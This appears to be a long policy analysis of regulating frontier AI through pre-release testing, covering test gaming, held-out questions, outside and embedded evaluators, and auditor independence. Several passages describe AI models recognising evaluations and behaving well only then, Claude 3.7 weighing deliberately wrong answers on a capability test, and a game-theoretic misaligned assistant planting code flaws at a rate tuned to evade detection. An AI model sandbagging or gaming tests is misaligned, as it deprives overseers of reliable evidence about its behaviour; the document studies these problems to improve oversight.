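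Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026, has been cited as an example of a limited-release trial. Such a trial is a good way to find harms that are common among users, but it is unlikely to reveal whether one user in a million could make a biological weapon. A regulator would therefore still need to test directly for dangerous capabilities before the trial begins.

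The 2023 version also argues that society loses little from compulsory trials, because a trial takes up only a small part of an algorithm's useful life. This argument is less convincing for frontier models, because a 60-day wait takes up a third of a model's useful life if a successor arrives after six months.

### Do fixed costs favour large companies?

A $2 million battery of tests would take 0.4% of annual revenue at a company that earns $500 million a year, but 20% at one that earns $10 million. In a footnote to the 2026 version, Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that fixed testing costs would leave some algorithms neither tested nor released. In the 2025 version, they warn that high compliance costs could stifle innovation and that dominant firms may shape regulation to suit themselves, but they don't estimate either effect.

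The usual way to spare small developers the cost of testing is to exempt them. California's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which can easily afford a $2 million test. But a new company with rich investors and few customers could be exempt even if it trained a model as dangerous as any of its rivals'. The EU bases its threshold on the computing power used in training, so it would cover that company, and anyone who can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford to test it. Delays from testing could still hurt a new company more, because an established company has other products to sell while it waits.

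But a fixed price is too low to deter the largest companies. If an unsafe model has a 1% chance of passing, a $2 million test deters only developers that expect to earn less than $200 million from the model. A developer that expects $2 billion would apply unless its chance of a false pass were below 0.1%, and even the rule that requires all five passes isn't that strict. To deter developers of the most profitable unsafe models, the regulator would have to raise the standard or the penalty for failing in line with what the developer stands to gain.

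## Can a known battery be gamed?

If developers know the tests in advance, they can raise an unsafe model's chance of passing without making it safer, as Volkswagen did with a published emissions test. The calculations so far used a fixed probability of 0.3 that an unsafe model passes each required test, whatever its developer does beforehand. That assumption becomes doubtful once the tests are public and a release worth $200 million depends on passing them.

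### How a developer can prepare

The most direct method is to train the model on the test questions or very similar ones. This can also happen by accident, because developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, which may include published tests. Researchers call this contamination.

Contamination can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on the test. Suppose a test of safeguards consists of 500 harmful requests that the model should refuse. A model that has learned to refuse those 500 looks well protected, even if it answers other harmful requests on the same subjects. But on a test of dangerous knowledge, a model that has memorised the answers scores high and looks more dangerous than it is. A developer that wants a low score on that kind of test gains more from weak elicitation than from contamination.

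A developer can also submit a different version from the one it releases. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of HP printers, which accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but rejected them after a later software update. Whether an AI developer does this on purpose or simply updates its model after testing, the regulator has no test results for the version people are using.

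The regulator wants some preparation, since a developer that expects a test of its virology safeguards may build better ones. But the regulator can't tell from a higher score alone whether the model has improved on the whole subject or only on the questions in the test.

### What preparation does to the evidence

In the numerical example, five passes out of five raise the probability that a model is safe from 0.50 to 0.996. Now suppose that preparation lifts an unsafe model's chance of passing each test from 0.3 to 0.8, while safe models still pass with probability 0.9. Each pass then multiplies the odds by only 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, instead of 3, and five passes give:

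P(safe, given five passes) = 0.9⁵ / (0.9⁵ + 0.8⁵) = 0.590 / (0.590 + 0.328) = 0.64

The regulator can recover much of the lost information with held-out items, questions or tasks the developer hasn't seen. If two of the five tests consist of held-out items and preparation doesn't help with them, an unsafe model passes all five with probability 0.8³ × 0.3² = 0.046, and five passes raise the regulator's belief that the model is safe to 0.93. The table gives the expected numbers for 1,000 models, half of them unsafe.

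| Held-out tests among the five | Safe models that pass all five | Unsafe models that pass all five | Belief in "safe" after five passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 295 | 164 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 295 | 61 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 295 | 23 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 295 | 9 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 295 | 1 | 0.996 |

Preparation weakens the more lenient rule, which requires only four passes out of five, even more. The number of unsafe models it accepts rises from about 15 without preparation to about 369 with preparation on all five tests.

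Passing known tests becomes weaker evidence of safety even if only a few developers prepare for them. If only one in five unsafe models has been prepared this way and the regulator can't tell which, five passes raise the regulator's estimated probability that a model is safe to 0.90. This also hurts developers that never trained on the tests, because their five passes count for less.

A gap between known and held-out results is also evidence about whether a model is safe. Suppose a model passes the three known tests and fails the two held-out ones. If developers never prepare models for the known tests, three passes out of five give a 0.36 probability that the model is safe. If they usually prepare unsafe models, the probability is only 0.03, because a safe model would rarely fail exactly the two tests that its developer hadn't seen.

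These figures hold only if preparing for the known tests does not help a model pass the held-out ones. If preparation raised an unsafe model's chance of passing each held-out test from 0.3 to 0.5, five passes with two tests held out would give 0.82 instead of 0.93. Keeping questions secret therefore helps less when they closely resemble the published ones.

### Should the regulator announce what it will test?

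A regulator can announce the subjects of its tests and hide only the questions, or it can hide both. Educators face the same choice with exams. Teachers who know what an exam will cover may neglect everything else, though their students at least learn the tested material. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares this choice to enforcing speed limits. If the police announce where they will be, drivers slow down there and speed elsewhere. If the police keep their locations secret, drivers may slow down everywhere or nowhere, depending on how much they stand to lose.

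The same reasoning applies to an AI regulator that knows of 20 dangers but can test for only five. Suppose it fines a developer $40 million for each unfixed danger it finds. If the regulator keeps the five subjects secret, it has a one in four chance of finding any given unfixed danger, so leaving a danger unfixed costs the developer $10 million on average. If it announces the subjects, the developer will pay up to $40 million to fix each of those five dangers and nothing to fix the other 15.

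| Cost of fixing one danger | Dangers fixed if the regulator announces the five | Dangers fixed if it keeps them secret |
|---|---|---|
| $6 million | 5 | 20 |
| $15 million | 5 | 0 |
| $50 million | 0 | 0 |

Secrecy therefore works well when dangers are easy to fix and badly when they are hard to fix. Lazear reaches a similar conclusion about schools, where the best rule depends on how difficult learning and monitoring are. Students who find learning hard need to know exactly what the exam requires, because the chance of being tested on anything in the subject won't motivate them to study.

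A regulator can change the outcome by raising the penalty. With a fine of $80 million, each unfixed danger would cost the developer $20 million on average, so the developer would fix all 20 even at $15 million each. A regulator that can block a release already has a heavy penalty, which favours keeping its subjects secret. One that can only publish results has a weaker threat and may achieve more by naming its subjects. It can still hide the questions within each subject, so that a developer has to deal with virology as a whole rather than 60 known questions.

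### When developers can fake the result

Economists have also studied how to set a pass mark when everyone can cheat at some cost. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) study a regulator that commits to a test and an applicant that can secretly falsify its inputs. Falsifying costs more the further the faked value is from the true one. Car emissions are one of their main examples.

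Suppose a regulator scores safety from 0 to 100 and wants to approve models whose true score is at least 50. Approval is worth $200 million to the developer, and each point of falsification costs $10 million, so no developer will fake more than 20 points. If the regulator sets the pass mark at 50, models with a true score as low as 30 can pass. If it sets the mark at 70, only models with a true score of 50 or more can profitably reach it, so the regulator approves exactly the models it wants to.

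This works only because safe developers cheat too. A model with a true score of 55 is good enough, but its developer has to fake 15 points to pass, at a cost of $150 million. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this "productive falsification" and prove that the best test must induce it. But money spent on faking does nothing for safety, so a regulator would do better to make faking more expensive. If each point cost $40 million to fake, a pass mark of 55 would be enough.

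When faking a score costs little, even a pass mark of 100 can't keep unsafe models out. At $2 million a point, a developer whose model has a true score of 49 would pay $102 million to fake a 100, because approval is worth $200 million. In the theory, the regulator's best response is to approve such a model with probability 0.49 if the developer reports its score honestly. Faking would then raise the chance of approval by 51 percentage points, which is worth $102 million, so the developer would be no better off. It seems very unlikely that a government would use a lottery to approve models it knows are unsafe, and it shouldn't when the risks are catastrophic.

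Perez-Richet and Skreta find that a better remedy is available if the regulator can observe how much an applicant has falsified. The regulator can then discount a good result in proportion, which makes faking less attractive. This requires more than two grades, because a bare pass leaves little to discount. Detection helps most when faking is cheap, and if faking is free, the regulator can't get any useful information without it. Training a finished model on a few hundred known questions probably costs very little compared with building the model, so comparing results on known and held-out questions looks more promising for AI than raising the pass mark.

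The order of the tests can also matter. Qiu and Shan (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Test Design*, consider an applicant that must meet two standards and can adjust itself before each test. Their example is a bank that buys easily sold assets before a liquidity test, then gets rid of them to look better on a test of its borrowing. China's standard has two refusal tests, which require a model to refuse harmful questions and to answer harmless ones. An AI developer could similarly use a very cautious version of its model to pass the first test and a very permissive version to pass the second.

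Qiu and Shan reach opposite conclusions for applicants that fake their qualities and those that improve them. They assume the regulator's priority is to let no unqualified applicant through.

- If applicants only fake, the tests should be stricter than the true standard, and the regulator should give them one after the other in a fixed order. Strict tests keep out the fakers but also some qualified applicants, and the fixed order makes it cheaper for the qualified ones to get past the strict tests.
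- If applicants really improve, the tests should match the true standard, and the regulator should give them together. An applicant that meets both standards at once is then qualified by definition.

Regulators will often not know which kind of applicant they face, since either kind might do additional safety training. The case for giving the tests together seems stronger for AI, because the advantage of a fixed order depends on knowing roughly how much effort faking takes, and no regulator knows this for frontier models. Giving all the tests to one identified version also prevents a developer from switching between a cautious model and a permissive one.

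### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness can also spoil a test, even if the developer is completely honest, because a model that recognises when it is being tested may behave well only then.

Gaming a known test doesn't require human-like cunning, because selection can produce the same result as a deliberate trick. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers evolved simple computer organisms and wanted to keep those that copied themselves slowly. The researchers checked copying speed only in certain episodes. The organisms that survived copied slowly in those episodes and quickly in all the others.

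Language models can say in writing that they recognise a test. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce the written reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 during a biology test, after the model had read that a high score would prevent its deployment. In that reasoning, the model identified the test and considered giving some deliberately wrong answers, but it then submitted correct ones. The episode shows that a model can recognise a test without gaming it, and that a low score on a dangerous-capability test need not mean a lack of ability.

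One of the two main ways researchers measure evaluation awareness is to ask the model. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that if given one test and one real conversation, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. This method measures whether a model can tell the difference when asked, which it may not do unprompted.

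The other way is to count how often a test comes up in a model's written reasoning, though this misses any recognition that the model doesn't write down. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during one OpenAI training run. Those models are now several generations old, but awareness was still rising with GPT-6.2 Astra.

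Apollo Research and OpenAI also found evidence that awareness of being tested changes models' behaviour. After they trained OpenAI's o3 not to act covertly, its rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But models behaved better when they reasoned that they were being tested than when they didn't, so the researchers could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement.

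How much this weakens a battery depends on whether recognition is spread across unsafe models or concentrated in some of them. If unsafe models recognise a fifth of all tests at random and pass those tests as often as safe models do, five passes still raise the probability that a model is safe to 0.98. If instead a fifth of the unsafe models recognise every test and the rest recognise none, no test can distinguish that fifth from safe models, and five passes give a probability of only 0.83. A regulator would therefore want to know how recognition varies between models, as well as how common it is overall.

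Training a model to stop mentioning tests would not solve the problem. Kovařík and colleagues cite an OpenAI experiment in which penalising visibly deceptive reasoning eventually removed the visible signs but not the behaviour. Likewise, if models mention tests less often, they may be recognising fewer tests or just mentioning fewer of those they recognise.

### A game between the tester and the model

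Kovařík and colleagues use game theory to work out what a test can still show if the model chooses its behaviour strategically. In one example, a company runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant and releases it only if it is never caught producing insecure code. Customers then use it 10,000 times. Before the tests, the company thinks the assistant is equally likely to be aligned, in which case it always writes secure code, or misaligned, in which case it wants to plant flaws after release.

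A simple calculation treats a misaligned assistant like a faulty machine that plants a flaw 1% of the time, both in tests and in real use. It would pass all 1,000 tests with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. By this calculation, the chance that an assistant with a clean result is misaligned is less than 1 in 20,000.

A strategic assistant would pick its own rate of sabotage. Assume that it can't tell tests from real use, gains one point for each flaw it plants after release, and gains nothing from honest work or from staying unreleased. If it plants flaws at rate p, its expected gain is:

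(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000p

The first part is the assistant's chance of passing the tests, and the second is what it gains afterwards. The assistant does best at p = 1/1,001, where it passes with probability 0.37 and then plants about ten flaws in 10,000 uses.

The company's clean result is now much weaker evidence. All aligned assistants pass, but so do 37% of misaligned ones, so the probability that an assistant that passes is aligned is 1 / 1.37 = 0.73. A thousand clean tests raise the company's confidence slightly less than a single pass does in the running example.

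More tests wouldn't help the company learn what kind of assistant it has either, but they would reduce sabotage. With 10,000 tests, the assistant's best rate of sabotage falls to 1/10,001 and the expected number of flaws after release falls from ten to one, while its chance of passing is still about 37%. If the assistant gained more than a thousandth as much from honest work after release as from a flaw, it would never plant one. Every assistant would then pass, so the company would learn nothing from the result, even though the tests had prevented all the harm.

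All this depends on the model being unable to tell a test from real use. If it always can, it behaves well in every test, and the results don't show how it will behave after release. They can still show that the model has an ability, since it can't easily demonstrate a skill it lacks, but they can't show that it lacks one.

A misaligned assistant may recognize only some situations, because some contain unmistakable signs of being a test or of being real and the rest are ambiguous. If real use often contains such signs, the assistant can behave well whenever it is in doubt and misbehave only when it is sure the use is real. The company then never catches it, however many tests it runs. If only the tests contain such signs, the assistant has no safer moment to wait for, so it may misbehave in ambiguous situations, some of which are tests. Developers therefore need to make tests more realistic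 and also keep real use from looking unmistakably real, for instance by restricting a newly released model to situations that the tests covered.

In a final version of the game, the assistant can do harm that the company can't recognise as harm. A misaligned assistant then never has a reason to behave honestly, however many tests the company runs.

Kovařík and colleagues call these models basic illustrations and warn against taking them too literally. Nobody knows whether a frontier AI model pursues goals consistently enough for the strategic version to apply. But the simple calculation also makes an assumption, and a developer that presents a thousand clean results as near-proof of safety should defend that assumption.

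### Held-out questions and their cost

Held-out questions work well against training on the test. They don't address weak elicitation, because a model without proper tools will do badly on both secret and public questions. They also don't prevent evaluation awareness, because a model can recognize that a completely new question is part of a test.

Reusing questions also makes a test easier to game, because a developer may be able to see the questions after a regulator tests a model on the developer's computers. Suppose the regulator keeps a pool of 1,000 questions and draws 100 at random for each model. On average, a developer would already have met 27% of the questions by its fourth model and 65% by its eleventh. The regulator can prevent this by retiring questions after use, which means writing 300 new ones a year for a developer that releases three models a year. Other developers could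 be tested on the same 300, as long as companies didn't share them.

Good replacement questions are expensive. *The Benchmark Ceiling* argues that a question separates strong models only if it is about as hard as the best of them can manage, and few people can write such questions. The questions also soon become too easy. Models passed the human level on SuperGLUE, a language test, within 18 months of its launch. On one hiring platform with over 1,000 professionals, the bonus over people's usual hourly pay was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. The data come from a single company and don't show how costs will rise as models improve, but they suggest that a regulator can't rely on cheap labour to write new questions.

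Rotation also makes results harder to compare. If this year's virology questions are harder than last year's, a model may pass because of the year it came out. The regulator can check for this by giving both sets of questions to older models that can't have seen either.

Even a secret test of the right difficulty may measure the wrong thing. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which six AI developers compete on 13 benchmarks and customers choose among their models. Language models make the strategic decisions for the developers, funders and regulator. The paper compares each benchmark score with how well the model serves the customers whose needs that benchmark is meant to reflect.

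When all the benchmarks switched from public to private questions, the gap between score and satisfaction shrank on 10 of the 13 and widened on the other three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The private questions tested a slightly different mix of abilities than the public ones. On the clinical benchmark, the private version gave less weight to medical knowledge and more to general reasoning, where the simulated models were stronger, so their scores rose even though they were no more useful. When the private questions had the same mix as the public ones, this consistent pattern disappeared.

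Dave and colleagues rightly present their simulation as a source of hypotheses. They chose the mix of abilities in each benchmark, and that choice partly determined which benchmarks got worse. Customer satisfaction is also very different from catastrophic risk. The warning is still useful to a regulator that publishes a description of its virology test but keeps the questions secret, because outsiders can't check whether the questions match the description.

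### Is the tested model the one people use?

Keeping the test questions secret does not stop a developer from submitting one model and releasing another. Checking that the model itself is the same is fairly simple. The developer can give the regulator a hash of the file it submits for testing, and an inspector can later compare it with a hash of the file used to serve customers.

Checking that the released model's file matches the tested one isn't enough, because a model's behaviour also depends on its instructions, tools and filters. The regulator can put some of the test questions to the public service and compare the answers with those on record. It needs to ask a reasonable number, since models don't answer identically every time. If the tested version gave harmful answers to 5% of requests and the released one does so for 15%, a sample of 20 would typically show one harmful answer before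 release and three after, which could easily be chance. With 200 requests the figures would be 10 and 30, a difference chance would rarely produce.

A rule against all changes to a model after testing would stop its developer from fixing safety problems, so the regulator would have to say in advance how large a change in behaviour requires a new test.

### The errors that secrecy can protect

If a test is private, outsiders cannot check it for mistakes, which are common even in well-known benchmarks. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, most of which Epoch AI keeps private. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43.

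SWE-bench Verified is a public set of 500 programming problems. OpenAI audited 138 that models often failed and reported in February 2026 that at least 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole set, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

These errors are especially worrying in tests of dangerous capabilities, because rejecting correct answers makes a model look safer. Suppose 16% of the questions on a virology test mark every correct answer as wrong. A model that can correctly answer 90% of the test's questions would score about 75%. If the warning threshold were 80%, the model would score below it and pass, and the developer would have no reason to complain about the faulty questions.

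Developers are likely to find errors that make a model look more dangerous than it is, provided they can see the questions they failed. A regulator that relied on their complaints would therefore correct those errors but miss the ones that make a model look safer. It needs reviewers who look equally hard for both kinds.

The two benchmarks don't settle whether tests should be public. Anyone could read SWE-bench Verified, yet its faults lasted for well over a year after its release in August 2024, and by then models had trained on some of it. FrontierMath was mostly private, and Epoch still corrected it. In both cases, finding the faults depended on someone with access rechecking the problems, which is more likely, but not guaranteed, when a test is public.

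*The Benchmark Ceiling* recommends keeping the live questions secret while publishing everything about how the test works: who runs it, who writes the questions and with what qualifications, how staff check for contamination, and when they retire questions. Its mathematical model can't prove this is best, because it assumes that publishing questions does harm and publishing procedures does good. Both assumptions are plausible. But public procedures alone would not have exposed a programming problem that rejects correct solutions, since readers would have to see the problem itself to notice the flaw.

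A regulator could also let outside specialists read the live questions under a duty of confidentiality, including questions that a developer disputes after a failure. It could publish each set after retiring it, when the questions have lost most of their value as secrets, so that anyone can look for mistakes. If a set turns out to be faulty, the regulator can recalculate the old scores and retest any model that passed because of the error. That correction may come a year late, after millions of people have used the model, so the confidential review has to come first.

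## Who should run or check the tests?

Someone has to keep a regulator's secret test questions, put them to each model and judge disputed answers. The regulator could leave that work to the developer, let the developer hire an outside evaluator, assign each developer an evaluator licensed by the state, or give it to a government institute.

| Who tests | Access | Expertise | Independence | Capacity |
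|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Complete | Knows its own model best | None | Large staff and computing budget |
| An evaluator the developer pays | Whatever the contract allows | Specialists in testing | Weak, because the developer can hire someone else | Small organisations |
| A licensed evaluator assigned by the state | Whatever the law requires | Specialists who meet a minimum standard | Stronger, because the developer can't dismiss it | Probably needs more evaluators than exist today |
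| A government institute | Negotiated, or required by law | Can draw on secret intelligence but may struggle to hire | No commercial ties, but exposed to politics | Depends on its budget |

The developer has the best access and the most staff, but the regulator doubts its disclosures. An outside tester has to negotiate with the developer over information that each wants to keep from the other, a problem that *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) examines. Testing on the developer's computers can expose the questions to the developer, while testing on the evaluator's requires handing over a model that was very expensive to train and that a thief could copy.

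Governments can demand access by law, but Thomas (2026) argues in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that rigid rules on hiring and pay make it hard for governments to attract experts. Private testers avoid that problem, but Gottheimer objects that they lack security clearances.

A government can also help design the tests and let a private company run them. In February 2025, the US institute that later became CAISI chose Scale AI as its first independent evaluator. Testing was voluntary, and developers could choose whether to share the results with the institute, according to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*. A developer could therefore have a qualified outsider run an official test and still hide a bad result.

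### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay a tester comes from factories in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with Gujarat's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visited three times a year and measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases.

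Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The written rules were strict. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose their certificate for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (just under $500) for an audit, while taking all the measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost the auditor about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors evidently weren't taking them all.

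The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around the state's two largest cities. For a random half of them, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
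- In the second year, they paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The more accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made back-checks at plants under the usual system, without warning the auditors. The auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors had reported readings just below the limit at 73% of plants, while the back-checks found readings in that range at only 19%.

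The results for all pollutants together show how reliable a clean report was under each system. The last two rows below follow from the first two, assuming the back-checks were correct and auditors never reported a clean reading as dirty.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
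| Chance that a reading over the limit gets a clean report | 65% | 14% |
| Chance that a clean report is true | 66% | 92% |

Under the usual system, a clean report was about 1.5 times as likely when the rules had been followed as when they had been broken. The reform raised that ratio to about 7 and cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but didn't end them.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a clean reading at a plant in the reformed system than at one in the old system. Better auditors joining the reformed system therefore can't explain the result.

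Plants also polluted less when their auditors told the truth. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that gap, which shrinks to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. The improvement came almost entirely from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

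Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, which suggests that the bonus helped. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on one another, and that back-checks would do little if plants could still choose lenient auditors.

For example, suppose an AI evaluator that reports a failure loses $5 million of future work from the developer. The regulator rechecks one report in five and always detects a false report when it checks. Lying is then profitable unless getting caught costs the evaluator at least $25 million, more than ten times the $2 million test battery in the earlier example. If the state assigns the evaluators, the developer can't withdraw future work, so a much smaller penalty is enough to deter lying.

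### What AI proposals have copied

AI proposals have mostly copied the auditor certification that Gujarat already had. The FRONTIER Act and California's SB 813 would both license private evaluators, but licensing doesn't determine which company each evaluator audits. Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor, much as Gujarat's plants did before the experiment. Duflo and colleagues knew of no market in which the audited party didn't hire the auditor directly.

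According to Stan Ventures, OpenAI gives outside assessors money or subsidised computing, and neither depends on their results. Paying regardless of results removes the most obvious incentive to please the developer, but the developer still decides whom to invite next time. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though it accepts free access and computing from the companies. It has no fee to lose, but it still can't test an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access.

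Thomas's proposal comes closest to a common pool. He wants an industry body modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision and is funded by industry fees. Every frontier developer would have to join, and the body could run the audits itself. But each developer would have a seat on its board, alongside independent directors, so the audited companies would help govern their auditor.

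These proposals most clearly lack back-checks. Thomas objects that a regulator checking private auditors would have to develop and run its own tests, which would duplicate the auditors' work. In Gujarat, though, back-checkers used the auditors' methods, and repeating a fifth of the readings was enough. AI tests should be easier to repeat than pollution readings, because a second tester can put the same questions to the same model, while a chimney's output changes from day to day. Elicitation is the harder problem. If both testers make a weak effort to draw out a model's capabilities, they will agree and both be wrong, so the back-checker should try harder than the first tester did.

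Random assignment would also need adjusting. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants, whereas AI has a handful of evaluators and about as many large developers. An evaluator may need months to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex cases.

### What outside testers have added

Even under voluntary arrangements, outsiders have published findings unfavorable to developers. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. A fixed set of tests would not have caught this problem, because the flaw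 was in Anthropic's reasoning rather than in a test score.

METR also investigated the Hugging Face attack, together with Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Their August report covers how OpenAI's agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. OpenAI had already disclosed the attack, but the report added an independent account of how it happened. To produce it, the investigators needed records of the agents' reasoning, which a tester who only sends questions to a finished model wouldn't have.

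In April, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was unable to verify a fix to the safeguards on GPT-5.5. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that outside testers it had engaged had confirmed the fix, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not run the tests properly on the final version. The public therefore had only OpenAI's word for it. AISI has technical experts and no commercial tie to OpenAI, but it still needed a working copy of the final version to check the fix.

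Testers also need access to a model's written reasoning to look for evaluation awareness, but developers currently decide whether they get it. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to become better at concealing their awareness. If they do, even access to the reasoning may no longer be enough.

OpenAI let METR read GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning and test both the final version and one with fewer restrictions. The access was good, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the resulting post, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top of it. METR had better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report* in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and see unpublished evidence. They could stop METR from revealing that evidence but had no editorial control over its conclusions.

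For outside testers, the right to publish matters as much as access to the model. If a developer can block their reports, it controls which ones appear, just as it does with its own, and readers can't tell how many, if any, it blocked.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Amodei pledged to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic with the same kind of access as employees, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match him. The idea is that evaluators who stay inside a company for months can follow a model through training and notice problems that no one thought to test for.

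Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Faculty, an AI company owned by the consultancy Accenture. According to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

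METR followed in October. Six of its staff now have Anthropic hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

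OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, sets out the terms, which are tighter than those METR has at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
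| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer | Four months; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence |
| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models in training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

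thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they break Altman's promise. The evaluators can't read the company's internal messages on Slack, can speak only to certain staff and don't check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can at least say so.

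Evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak to outsiders.

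Another weakness is the small number of reviewers. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says six people can't audit a frontier laboratory. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and notes that large banks have teams of resident examiners. His criticism is fair if the aim is to certify Anthropic as safe. Six people can still find a serious problem, but if they report none, they may not have had time to get to one.

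In July, the European AI Office presented a draft system for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence to experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says evaluators should be free of the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. If the office applies the financial requirement strictly, it could rule out an arrangement like Faculty's.

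A second workshop, in January 2027, will deal with embedded evaluators. In its *Call for participants*, the European Commission asks what they should be allowed to see, when a developer may redact or delay their findings, and whether individuals should rotate or wait before moving to another job. Rotation would address the risk that evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for a year come to see its problems as the staff do. Gujarat's auditors hardly faced this risk because their visits lasted only a day.

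### Should the regulator oversee the company or the model?

Embedded evaluators mostly examine a company's conduct, while a fixed battery of tests examines a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should focus on the company.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that the computing power used in training, the usual legal threshold for deciding which developers to cover, is an increasingly poor guide to danger. In 2024, OpenAI's small o1-mini model outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, partly because it used more computing power to reason before answering. The computing power used in training is also hard to measure. If a training run fails halfway and the developer restarts it, a regulator has to decide whether to count the failed run. Developers could exploit such ambiguities to stay just under the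 threshold. A law that instead covered any company spending more than a certain amount on AI research would avoid disputes over how to count computing power, and it would apply to perhaps five to ten firms in the United States.

They also want the rules to focus on what a company does. Some dangers have little to do with a finished model, such as an employee sabotaging a safety system or a thief stealing a new training method. Others arise during training or, as in the Hugging Face attack, during internal testing.

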